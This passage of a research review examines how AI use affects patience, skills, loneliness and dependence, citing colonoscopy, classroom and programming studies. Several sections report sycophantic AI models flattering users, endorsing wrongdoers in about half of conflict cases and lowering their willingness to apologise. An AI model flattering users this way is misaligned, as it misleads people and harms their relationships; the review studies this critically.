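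The closest experiments concern a momentary effect. *Time is shrinking in the eye of AI* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) found that people made more impatient choices when an adviser was an AI than when it was human. In one experiment in *Artificial intelligence makes consumers more impatient* (Petrova, 2026), participants imagined booking a holiday and waited 20 seconds for advice. They then chose between a rebate of $30 immediately and one of $35 in four weeks. More of those who had waited for an AI took the $30, and they felt that four weeks was further away. Li and colleagues' explanation is that AI brings speed to mind, which makes any delay seem longer.

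The details don't fit the claim that instant answers make people impatient. In another of the experiments, the AI made people less patient only if they had to wait 15 seconds for it. When it answered immediately, they chose as patiently as people with a human adviser. The effect also disappeared when participants learned that the AI took extra time to do a better job, or when they saw a calendar date instead of "one month". An effect that a change of wording can remove is unlikely to be a change in character. The choices were also hypothetical, and participants made them after a single encounter with the AI.

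Research on slow chatbots shows that users mildly dislike waiting. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) found that long waits made users less likely to keep asking questions but had no detectable effect on how they judged the answers. Users rated answers that appeared all at once lower than the same answers shown gradually. People abandoned slow websites long before chatbots existed, so these findings don't show that AI has made people less patient.

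Surveys can't easily separate cause from effect. Zhu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Double-Edged Sword of AI Efficiency*, surveyed 576 students and found that those who preferred immediate rewards were more dependent on AI. The impatience may well have come first, since impatient people have an obvious reason to like a tool that answers at once. Robayo-Pinzon, Rojas-Berrio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative artificial intelligence (GenAI) use and dependence*, asked 420 people at universities in Bogotá to choose between access to AI and various sums of money, some of them delayed by three months. How much they valued access barely correlated with how dependent they felt (−0.05), but the choices did not measure their patience in general.

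Evidence on impatience with colleagues is even scarcer. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) speculates that office workers may come to expect colleagues to be as agreeable as AI and to understand requests full of typos and ambiguities, but leaves this for future research to test. The closest measurement comes from Ibrahim and colleagues, who found that after talking to a sycophantic AI, people expected to need slightly more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand them than after talking to a neutral one (d = 0.18). This finding is about effort more than speed.

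Impatience with machines may not spread to people, since users seem to expect different things of each. Participants in the study by Yu and colleagues thought an AI would save them 68 seconds on a task, but that a highly intelligent person would save them only 17. In *Hear You in Silence* (2026), which tested a chatbot that paused before replying, a minority of users took its slowness as a sign of failure because they thought a machine should be faster than a human. Someone who thinks this way could get angry at a chatbot that takes a minute but be content to wait a few hours for a colleague's reply.

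## What happens to skills that are handed over

People may get fewer right answers on a test because they have lost an ability or because they gave up sooner. Their effort can return after a night's sleep, but they have to relearn a lost ability. Cognitive offloading, such as storing appointments in a phone, saves effort, but someone who offloads a task every day also stops practising it. *Ontological deskilling* describes a common explanation for skill loss in medicine, that clinicians who delegate to automated systems get fewer chances to repeat a task, correct their mistakes and consolidate what they know.

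### Three reasons for doing worse without AI

Suppose three accountants struggle with a tax return while their AI assistant is offline. Anna prepared returns well for years but has forgotten the rules since she began delegating the work. Ben joined straight from university and never learned the rules. Chloe still knows the rules, but she is used to the assistant pointing out missing items and needs a few days to get back into the habit of looking for them herself.

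Strictly, "deskilling" means losing a skill, and only Anna has lost one. Ben's problem is "never-skilling". *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits that term to Berzin and Topol, along with "mis-skilling", which means learning something false from an AI system's errors. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* uses "upskilling inhibition" for the loss of opportunities to learn. Chloe has a temporary slump. Researchers need a different study design to detect each of these problems.

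| Process | People to study | Result that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Losing a skill | People who had the skill before they used AI | Unaided performance falls over months of AI use, compared with similar people who kept practising, and stays low after time to readjust |
| Never acquiring a skill | Beginners whom researchers randomly assign to learn with or without AI | The AI group does worse on a later test without AI |
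| Temporary slump | People who had the skill and have just lost the tool | Unaided performance falls, then recovers without retraining |

People can do worse without AI than with it and still be no less able than they were before using it. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) cites research by Wiles and co-authors, who compared AI to an exoskeleton because consultants without technical training lost their extra ability at data science when they no longer had AI.

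### Colonoscopy before and after AI

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can become cancerous. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer.

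Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system in late 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen. The system switched on or off automatically according to the date, so the same doctors continued to do some colonoscopies without it. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

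In the three months or so before these doctors started using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas (the type most likely to become cancer) found per patient did not change, but these were too rare for the study to rule out a sizeable drop.

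The study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the lower detection rate. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. Total procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the heavier workload could have lowered the rate. He also doubted that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months.

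One of the study's results supports these doubts. When the AI was on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, down from 28.4% before AI was introduced. This difference could be due to chance, but a busier schedule or a change in patients could also have lowered detection after the introduction, both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of AI because the doctors in them had already become worse at working without it.

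The drop was also uneven. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The women accounted for about two thirds of the overall drop, although they did only about a quarter of the procedures. Budzyń and colleagues note that rates fell furthest at the centres where they were initially highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to drift back towards the average. That could explain why some doctors' rates fell further than others', but not why the overall rate fell, since unusually low rates should have risen.

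Even if the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have kept their skill and used it less. They switched between days with AI and days without it, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that they became less motivated and less focused when working without AI. The paper cites an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies with AI. A doctor used to waiting for a box on the screen is in the same position as Chloe.

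### What happened when doctors stopped using the AI

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), came closer to separating lost skill from a temporary slump. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers recorded how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

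| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six with over 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after using AI than before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may therefore fade once doctors stop using the system altogether.

This is reassuring, but the trial could have missed some skill loss. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The confidence interval for their before-and-after comparison includes a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors were still learning, so gains from two years of ordinary practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. The trial also did not count polyps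 under 5 mm, which are easier to overlook.

In a three-year study by Okumura and co-authors, doctors' detection rates without AI did not decline after AI was introduced. A commentary, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years.

Reviews from 2026 treat clinical deskilling as a possibility that needs more research. *Augmentation or erosion?*, published in October, classes it as a "signal", meaning that the evidence comes from a single study or from designs open to other explanations. Its author, José Daniel Sánchez, counts only the Polish study as direct evidence. He selected his sources by judgement and did not include the Norwegian trial, which had appeared in June and would have further weakened the case for deskilling. He also warns that researchers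 usually design trials to detect benefits, so a lack of strong evidence of harm does not show that AI is safe. Budzyń and two co-authors, replying to letters about their study, describe it as hypothesis-generating.

Some reviews make the evidence of deskilling seem stronger by including other problems. A review by Heudel, as summarised on the website Human-AI Coevolution, lists the Polish result as evidence of deskilling alongside a 12% rise in false alarms among radiologists who saw wrong AI prompts. But those radiologists were using AI at the time, and following a wrong prompt is automation bias, which can happen on someone's first day with a system, before they have lost any skill.

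### School mathematics with two versions of GPT-4

The evidence that AI can stop people learning is stronger, because researchers can assign learners at random. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, reports a trial with nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then the students did practice problems and sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

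Some classes practised with only their notes and textbook. Others also had either a plain chatbot based on GPT-4 or a tutoring version of it. The researchers gave the tutoring version the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and told it to offer hints without giving away the answer.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28% | 32% |
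| Plain chatbot | 42% | 27% |
| Tutoring chatbot | 65% | 32% |

Each chatbot group's score here is the average of the group without a chatbot plus that chatbot's estimated effect. The plain chatbot lowered exam scores by 5.4 percentage points, which Bastani and colleagues report as a 17% reduction from the comparison group's 32.1. The drop is about 0.2 standard deviations, which is small by convention. Both the practice and the exam counted towards students' grades, unlike in the fraction experiments by Liu and colleagues, so low stakes are a less likely explanation here.

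Students misjudged how much they had learned. Those who used the plain chatbot did not think they had done worse, and those who used the tutoring chatbot thought they had done better than they had. A student who trusts such an impression has no reason to change how they study.

Students most often asked the plain chatbot, "What is the answer?" When the researchers asked it the same question ten times for each problem, it was right only 51% of the time. The chatbot's errors greatly reduced scores on the practice problems but made little clear difference to scores on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues therefore conclude that the main harm came from students relying on it for answers.

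This conclusion is plausible but less secure than the overall result. In the same analysis, the estimated harm from a chatbot that made no errors was 3.5 points, which could be due to chance. The tutoring chatbot differed from the plain one in accuracy and in willingness to give answers, so it is unclear from the trial which difference protected learning. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, so a student who copies from one will learn fewer wrong methods but may be even less inclined to work through the problem.

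The exam came straight after the practice, so it could not show whether the gap lasted. *PAUSE* (2026) describes an analysis of 3.2 million exchanges with an online tutor over ten years. After ChatGPT's release, students spent much less time on problems that AI could easily do for them, and they later did worse on supervised tests of what they remembered. But the analysis was not a randomized experiment, and the students' schooling changed in other ways over those years.

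### Programmers learning a new library

Shen and Tamkin tested whether AI stops adults from learning on the job. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had not learned Trio, a code library for running several operations at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a full solution. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz, worth 27 points, without AI.

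The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those who coded by hand, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference is large (d = 0.74), but with so few people the true effect could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 1.3. The AI group finished in about 23 minutes and the other group in 25, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in scores is 17 percentage points, or a quarter of the other group's score, though InfoQ (2026) reported that AI users scored "17% lower". It is about three times the 5.4-point gap in the Turkish exams, which reports also describe as 17%.

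The biggest difference was on questions about finding and explaining errors in code. An assistant that writes working code spares its user such errors, and Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| How people used the assistant | Average time | Quiz score |
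|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions until they understood it | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 22 min | 65% |
| Had it write all the code | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Started with questions but ended up delegating the code | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or check errors | 31 min | 24% |

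People who asked for explanations or concepts scored about as well as those without AI, or better. Those who had the assistant fix their errors took longest and learned least, so spending more time on a task is not enough to learn from it. People who delegated the code could also learn from it, provided they went back to it afterwards.

These comparisons are much weaker than the overall result. The 26 AI users averaged about four to a group, and they chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious or able ones may have asked better questions. The researchers also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which discouraged people from stopping to understand. Employees with deadlines face similar pressure, but people taking a course usually don't.

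### Brain recordings

In 2025, Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes while 54 people wrote essays. A third used ChatGPT, a third used a search engine and a third used no tool. The ChatGPT group had the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different brain areas is linked. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and were worst at quoting them. Only 18 people took part in a final session, where those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it. The differences did not fully disappear, which the researchers called "cognitive debt".

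In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculated that it needed about 159 participants. They point out that the study does not make clear how it corrected for up to 1,000 statistical tests, and that it contradicts itself on the direction of one result about quoting. Weaker connectivity could reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation, and people will naturally struggle to quote sentences they didn't write. The search engine group quoted as well as the group without tools, so using an outside aid did not in itself impair memory. The study shows at most that people engage less with an essay when ChatGPT writes some of it, and provides no good evidence of lasting damage to the brain.

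### When AI helps people learn

An AI system can also give learners practice and feedback that they would not otherwise get. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people did mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors or no help. Learners who got ChatGPT's help had a learning gain of 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who got no help. Their average gain was also higher than that of learners who got the human tutors' help, but this difference could be due to chance. The trial by Contractor and Reyes described earlier also found that access to an assistant improved scores on a later test taken without AI.

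These results are compatible with the Turkish ones. Prepared hints and worked solutions support a learner's own attempt, while an open chat window lets the learner skip it. AI help is also more likely to improve learning when the alternative is no help at all, whereas the Turkish students without AI had a textbook, notes and a lesson just before. *Unlocking potential in underachieving learners* found that an AI mentor could help disadvantaged students manage their own learning when it focused on strategy and was not allowed to supply answers.

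### Which skills are worth keeping

Many of the skills that people now hand to AI may turn out to be like long division. Few people regret that calculators made them slower at it, because calculators are cheap, always to hand and almost never wrong, and the time once spent practising can go to something more useful. Blease, quoted by the health forum HIFA, expects some deskilling among doctors and thinks this is not necessarily bad if AI becomes consistently better at the task. Similarly, Shen and Tamkin left code writing out of their programming quiz, partly because they expected remembering exact syntax to matter less as AI tools improve.

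In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation". A doctor who no longer has to search every frame for growths might pay more attention to exposing hidden parts of the bowel and deciding which growths matter. They argue that reallocation becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills people need if the AI is absent, impaired or misleading.

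How much an absent tool matters depends on how often it is absent. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by g percentage points when it is on, and regular use lowers the rate by l points when it is off. If p is the share of colonoscopies with AI, patients gain on average when

p × g > (1 − p) × l, or p > l / (g + l)

Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy by an average of 8.1 percentage points. They estimate that doctors who are used to AI lose 6 points when it is off. On those figures, AI would have to be on for more than 43% of procedures (6 / 14.1) to raise detection overall. If doctors in the trials had already lost 6 points without AI, the true gain would be only 2.1 points and the threshold would be 74% (6 / 8.1). On either assumption, a hospital that always uses AI does better than if it had never used it, despite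 the lost skill, but one that uses it on alternate days may do worse.

Performance that is good on average can still be disastrous on the day the tool fails. A pilot whose autopilot disconnects in a storm, for example, has no time to relearn how to fly by hand. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot for this reason.

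The comparison with calculators is weakest when people need a skill to check the AI's work. Someone who types 40 × 600 instead of 40 × 60 can spot the mistake with only a rough sense of the right answer. But a programmer needs much the same knowledge to find a subtle flaw in code as to write it, and debugging was where AI users in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fell furthest behind. Losing such a skill also makes checking less worthwhile, because each check catches fewer errors, so people may sensibly check less and lose more of the skill.

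This argument assumes that people's checks work. Anthropic's automated check blocked far more dangerous commands than its human testers did, and an unskilled person with a good checking tool may be safer than a skilled one without it. Perhaps only some people in each profession need to keep the skill. But others must learn it to replace them eventually, which makes never-skilling the more serious long-term problem. Experts who are out of practice can usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, while a firm whose juniors have always delegated the work will eventually have nobody to teach it.

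## Relying on AI for help once sought from people

A junior accountant who needs to know how to record a lease can ask an AI assistant instead of the colleague at the next desk. The colleague might refuse, and if he helped, she would owe him a favour. Asking the assistant has almost none of these drawbacks, so she may take most of her questions to it even if his answers are slightly better.

But the colleague might also have mentioned a client who is about to leave, or asked how her house move went, and the next week he might have come to her with a question of his own. Zhao and colleagues cite research suggesting that even minimal contact like this can improve people's mood and sense of belonging. They write that AI could reduce such contact by replacing the person someone would have asked, or by taking over a task that would have involved other people.

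AI could also have the opposite effect, if people spend the time it saves with friends. And losing some requests does little harm, since a colleague who used to get ten questions a day may prefer to get three.

### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues tested these possibilities in an experiment that asked 306 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for 14 days and 319 to do so for one day. About 84% of participants named productivity as their most frequent use of AI, and a fifth said they had never used it socially.

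The effects below are differences between the 14-day and one-day groups, in standard deviations, after allowing for where each group started.

| Outcome | Effect of 14 days without AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | −0.10 | Yes |
| Loneliness two weeks after use resumed | −0.16 | Yes |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social support | +0.10 | Yes |
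| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No (narrowly) |
| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | No |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | No |

The effects on loneliness are small. With a difference of 0.10 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person from the 14-day group would be less lonely than one from the one-day group about 53% of the time. At the follow-up, the figure would be about 55%.

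The result during the two weeks is also fragile, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.19 to −0.01. Zhao and colleagues treated loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses, and a simple correction for testing both would leave the loneliness result just short of statistical significance. They also planned their sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more, though measuring people repeatedly made their estimates more precise.

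Participants who expected a break from AI to do them good may have reported that it did. If this were the whole explanation, their emotional state and general well-being should have improved too, but neither clearly did. Participants may still have guessed that the researchers were interested in their social lives, because a daily survey asked how many people they had seen.

Oddly, the effect on loneliness was larger after people had gone back to AI. They may have kept up habits they formed during the break, such as having lunch with colleagues. The 14-day group also said they were using AI less than the one-day group, but the ChatGPT records that some participants shared showed no clear difference. Who answered the follow-up may also have affected the result, because 76% of the 14-day group responded, compared with 66% of the one-day group.

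People in the 14-day group did not work longer hours without AI. This counts against the idea that AI had been freeing a lot of their time for friends, although they may have got less done in the same hours.

### What participants said had changed

At the end of the two weeks, Zhao and colleagues asked the 14-day group how their social interactions had changed. About 42% of the answers described an improvement, about as many described little or no change, and 9% described worse or mixed experiences.

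Only 7.7% of answers, or about 20 people, mentioned asking others for help that they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. A larger share (18.8%) mentioned seeking more contact in general. Another 9.2% mentioned free time or fewer distractions because they spent less time on their devices.

So the accountant's case, in which a question moves from a person to a machine, may explain only a small part of the effect. Some of the rest could come from spending less time at a screen. Experiments have also found that people do more offline when they give up social media, which few people use mainly to get help with tasks. But people probably forget most small requests, such as asking a partner how long to boil an egg, and are unlikely to mention them in a survey two weeks later.

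Giving up AI reduced loneliness more among people who had had their ChatGPT accounts for longer, regardless of how much they used AI each day. The heaviest daily users did not benefit most, which is evidence against reduced screen time as the main explanation. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI becomes more deeply embedded in people's routines over time. This is some of the better evidence that a long-standing habit matters, but the researchers could not assign account age, and people who signed up early may differ from later users in other ways.

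### Adding AI conversations instead of removing them

In a much larger experiment, reported in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked French adults to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with their lives and more depressed in mood, and they ate dinner alone more often. According to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, the experiment had 12,365 participants, and the AI group also spent less time in person with friends and family.

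The results of adding AI and removing it agree, which is reassuring, but the French participants were discussing their personal lives, which few of the American ones did much. The control group also had no daily task, and writing about one's problems every day for a month might lower some people's mood even without a chatbot. Fréget told Osmonbekov that AI conversations may sometimes prolong rumination or reinforce grievances.

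Chatbots can make people feel less lonely for a short time. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to a companion chatbot every day for a week and were less lonely after each session than before it. But loneliness also declined in a comparison group, so the chatbot cannot account for all of the improvement over the week. In a two-week experiment described in PsyPost's *AI chatbots offer empathy but still fail to cure loneliness*, students who texted a randomly chosen fellow student every day became less lonely, while those who texted a highly supportive chatbot did not.

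Studies that only observe people can't settle whether loneliness leads to chatbot use or chatbot use leads to loneliness. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries in which lonely people were more likely to turn to chatbots for company, and those who did became lonelier later. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to different kinds of chatbot interaction for four weeks. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI study finds links between ChatGPT use and loneliness* reports that people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. However, participants chose how much time to spend, and no group went without a chatbot.

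### Advice from an assistant that agrees

People may take practical questions to AI because asking is easy. With personal questions, they may also prefer the way it answers. Ibrahim and colleagues first asked 228 people what support they would want when seeking personal advice. People wanted emotional support much more from someone close to them than from an AI (d = 0.77), but wanted practical information about equally from both. In a second experiment, 391 people discussed a personal matter with either a sycophantic AI, which affirmed their views, or a neutral one. They rated the sycophantic AI no higher for information, but higher for making them feel valued (d = 0.73) and for emotional support (d = 0.54), which people in the first study had wanted more from someone close to them.

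In a third experiment, with 592 people, those who had talked to the sycophantic AI were more likely to feel afterwards that they had discussed the matter enough (d = 0.26). Someone who feels this way has less reason to talk to a friend about it.

In the three-week study of 1,364 people, users of the sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask close friends and family. The difference between these two ratings was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than among users of the neutral AI (d = 0.19). Users of the sycophantic AI were also less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70 (d = 0.20).

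Both differences are small, and most people in both groups were presumably fairly content with their social lives. The groups spent about the same amount of time with others (d = −0.03). Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that people's perceptions changed but their behaviour did not. They explain the change by suggesting that people judge their friends partly by comparison with the AI. Users of the neutral AI felt more understood by the people in their lives than by the AI, by 0.56 points, but for users of the sycophantic AI the gap was only 0.13 points. This narrower gap statistically accounted for about 41% of the difference in satisfaction.

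The shift towards asking the AI appeared early and persisted, so it may be a quick reaction to a pleasant adviser more than a habit that builds with each conversation. The study's three weeks were too short to tell whether the shift would eventually keep people away from their friends. The researchers chose topics where users were considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, because flattery matters most there, so the effect is probably smaller for someone who mostly asks for spreadsheet formulas.

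This does not contradict Zhao and colleagues' finding that people saw others more when they gave up AI, since the sycophantic and neutral AIs could reduce social contact equally.

### Apologies after a conversation with AI

An adviser who always agrees could also harm the relationships people ask about. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average.

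Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with an AI that either validated what they had done or disapproved of it. After eight exchanges, those who received validation felt about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in two further experiments, in which 1,605 people imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received validation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

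These numbers do not show how much of the difference came from validation. Some of it may have come from the disapproving AI making people more willing to apologise than they were at the start. Cheng and colleagues say they left out a neutral AI for comparison because people often took neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim and colleagues did compare a sycophantic AI with a neutral one, in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. The sycophantic AI made people no more likely to blame the other person and no worse at seeing that person's side.

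Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a human had written the reply, and validation still changed their judgement by about as much. A loyal friend who says "you did nothing wrong" may do the same damage. But a friend may know the other person in the argument or get tired of hearing about it, while an assistant will discuss it at any hour.

People like being agreed with. In Ibrahim and colleagues' last experiment, 54.6% of 500 people who tried three unlabelled styles of AI chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Companies therefore have a commercial reason to keep their assistants agreeable, whatever their rules about fostering reliance. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who received validation were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. "Dependence" in the paper's title refers to this intention to return, which is a weak sense of the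 word because people who plan to use an assistant again may still be able to manage without it.

### What dependence questionnaires measure

Some researchers go further and describe heavy use as addiction, relying mostly on questionnaires. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use. Nearly all were surveys, most questioned people only once, and more than half studied university students.

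Researchers adapted many of the questionnaires from work on other behaviour. Some took questions about social media, smartphones or computers and substituted AI, while others started from the psychiatric criteria for gaming disorder. One study included seven items from a scale for fast-food addiction. Building a questionnaire this way assumes that AI use resembles an addiction, so high scores cannot show that it does.

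The items also measure several things at once. Dagnino and colleagues quote these four from a single questionnaire:

- "I always prefer to use ChatGPT to find information"
- "My life is filled with conversations with ChatGPT"
- "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT"
- "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend"

Suppose people rate each of four items from 1 to 5. A translator who uses ChatGPT all day and never thinks about it in the evening might answer 5, 5, 1 and 1. A lonely student who keeps trying to stop might answer 2, 2, 4 and 4. Both score 12, but only the student has a problem that resembles addiction.

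Five of the reviewed studies used another questionnaire, which covers feelings of vulnerability, concern about performance and fear of becoming obsolete. An employee who worries that AI will take their job could score highly on it while hardly using AI. A third questionnaire has a scale for "functional dependence", but according to Dagnino and colleagues, the scale mostly measures trust in the system's answers. A person who trusts those answers would not necessarily struggle without the system.

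High scorers tend to have other difficulties. In the studies that measured addictive or compulsive use, depression was the most consistent correlate. Depressed people may turn to AI, heavy use may make people depressed, or a third factor such as isolation may cause both.

### Whether heavy use is an addiction

*People are not becoming "AIholic"* argues that researchers are treating ordinary enthusiasm for AI as a disease, a mistake experts have made before when a new technology spread quickly. It says that frequent use is not enough to call a behaviour addictive, which requires convincing evidence of harm and impaired control, among other things. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, also does not treat problematic chatbot use as an established diagnosis, but allows that instant rewards and emotional attachment may contribute to compulsive use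 in vulnerable people. The evidence for any firm conclusion is thin. Yan (2026), in *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, examined 22 empirical studies and rated the evidence from 16 as weaker and from six as moderate.

UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes an analysis of posts by users, some of whom could not stop thinking about a chatbot or became anxious when they tried to quit. One reported chest pain when not chatting with it. Most of the patterns it identified involved role-play or emotional attachment, but one consisted of endless questions and answers, which is closer to how people use a general assistant. The posts are evidence that some users are in distress, but they can't establish how common this is.

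Attachment is separate from addiction. An article from Harvard lists four signs of an attachment relationship: wanting to stay close to someone, feeling distress at separation, seeking them out for comfort, and drawing enough security from them to explore the world independently. Julian De Freitas, a researcher at Harvard, argues that AI companions can evoke these responses. An office worker who swears when ChatGPT goes down before a deadline shows none of these signs, because they are upset about the unfinished report.

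*When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* suggests distinguishing dependence from attachment by asking whether an equally capable assistant would do instead. Someone who switches from ChatGPT to Claude without regret may depend on AI, but is not attached to either system. The same editorial describes a 15-item attachment questionnaire that scores "social substitution", or using AI in place of human contact, separately from emotional closeness. Separate scores would suit the accountant at the start of this section, who feels nothing for her assistant but has stopped talking to her colleague.

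A more direct test of dependence is to take AI away and see how people cope. Zhao and colleagues asked regular users to abstain for 14 days. Of those who completed the final survey, 81% had abstained without a lapse, and their emotional state was not detectably worse than that of people who had abstained for a day. This is hard to reconcile with widespread addiction among people who use AI for practical tasks, although the people most attached to AI probably never signed up for the study.

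## Whether habits with AI carry over to how people treat each other

A manager might spend the morning typing "shorter" and "no, redo the second part" to an AI assistant, then review a trainee's draft in the afternoon. If the morning makes her curter or harsher with the trainee, her habit with the AI has carried over to a person. Shao and colleagues labelled more than four fifths of conversations blunt, so most users have a curt style that could carry over. In several experiments, people treated others slightly worse straight after dealing with an AI, but few of these experiments had much to do with giving orders.

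### Three ways it could happen

Practice is the simplest explanation for how habits with AI would carry over to people. A manager types curt instructions to an AI, gets good drafts within seconds and learns that curtness works. Eventually she is curt with her trainee too, without meaning to be.

Contrast would change her standards. The trainee takes a day to do what the AI assistant does in a minute, and he argues about the changes. He now seems slow and difficult to her, although he is no worse than the trainees she had before.

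Assimilation would change her idea of what people are. If the assistant seems almost human, she comes to think of people and machines as more alike, and she may start to see the trainee as having fewer feelings to hurt.

| Explanation | What should make the effect stronger | Would watching an AI be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | Giving more orders, especially to an AI that resembles a person | No |
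| Contrast | An AI that is faster, better or more agreeable | Perhaps |
| Assimilation | An AI that seems to have feelings | Yes |

The explanations also predict different effects for polite users. If practice is the cause, someone who always says "please" to an assistant should treat people no worse, and might even become kinder to them, whereas if contrast is the cause, polite users should become just as impatient with their colleagues as blunt ones. All three processes could operate at once, which makes them hard to separate in an experiment.

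### The norm leakage hypothesis

Gu and colleagues give the fullest statement of the practice explanation. For decades, researchers mostly studied how people apply the manners they use with each other to machines, as when someone thanks a cash machine. Norm leakage, their term for carryover, would instead go from machines to people.

Research into behavioural spillover has found, for instance, that people who recycle at work are more likely to recycle at home. This could be because people like to be consistent, and because they partly work out what they are like from what they do. Someone who issues commands to an AI all day might come to see himself as a person who doesn't bother with pleasantries.

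Spillover is more likely when two situations seem alike. Typing a request to a chatbot is very similar to typing one to a coworker, so Gu and colleagues expect more spillover from current assistants than from older, clumsier ones. They also expect sycophancy to multiply the effect. An assistant that cheerfully agrees to a blunt demand rewards the bluntness. Its users may come to expect "high competence coupled with low autonomy" from everyone they deal with, and to see a coworker who asks for a reason as obstructive.

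Gu and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their case. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on short-term effects. Researchers have barely tested whether the effect is larger among heavy users. Some people may practise patience with AI, and others may use a commanding style only with machines. Messaging apps also encouraged short, direct messages before chatbots did, so a rise in curt emails would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

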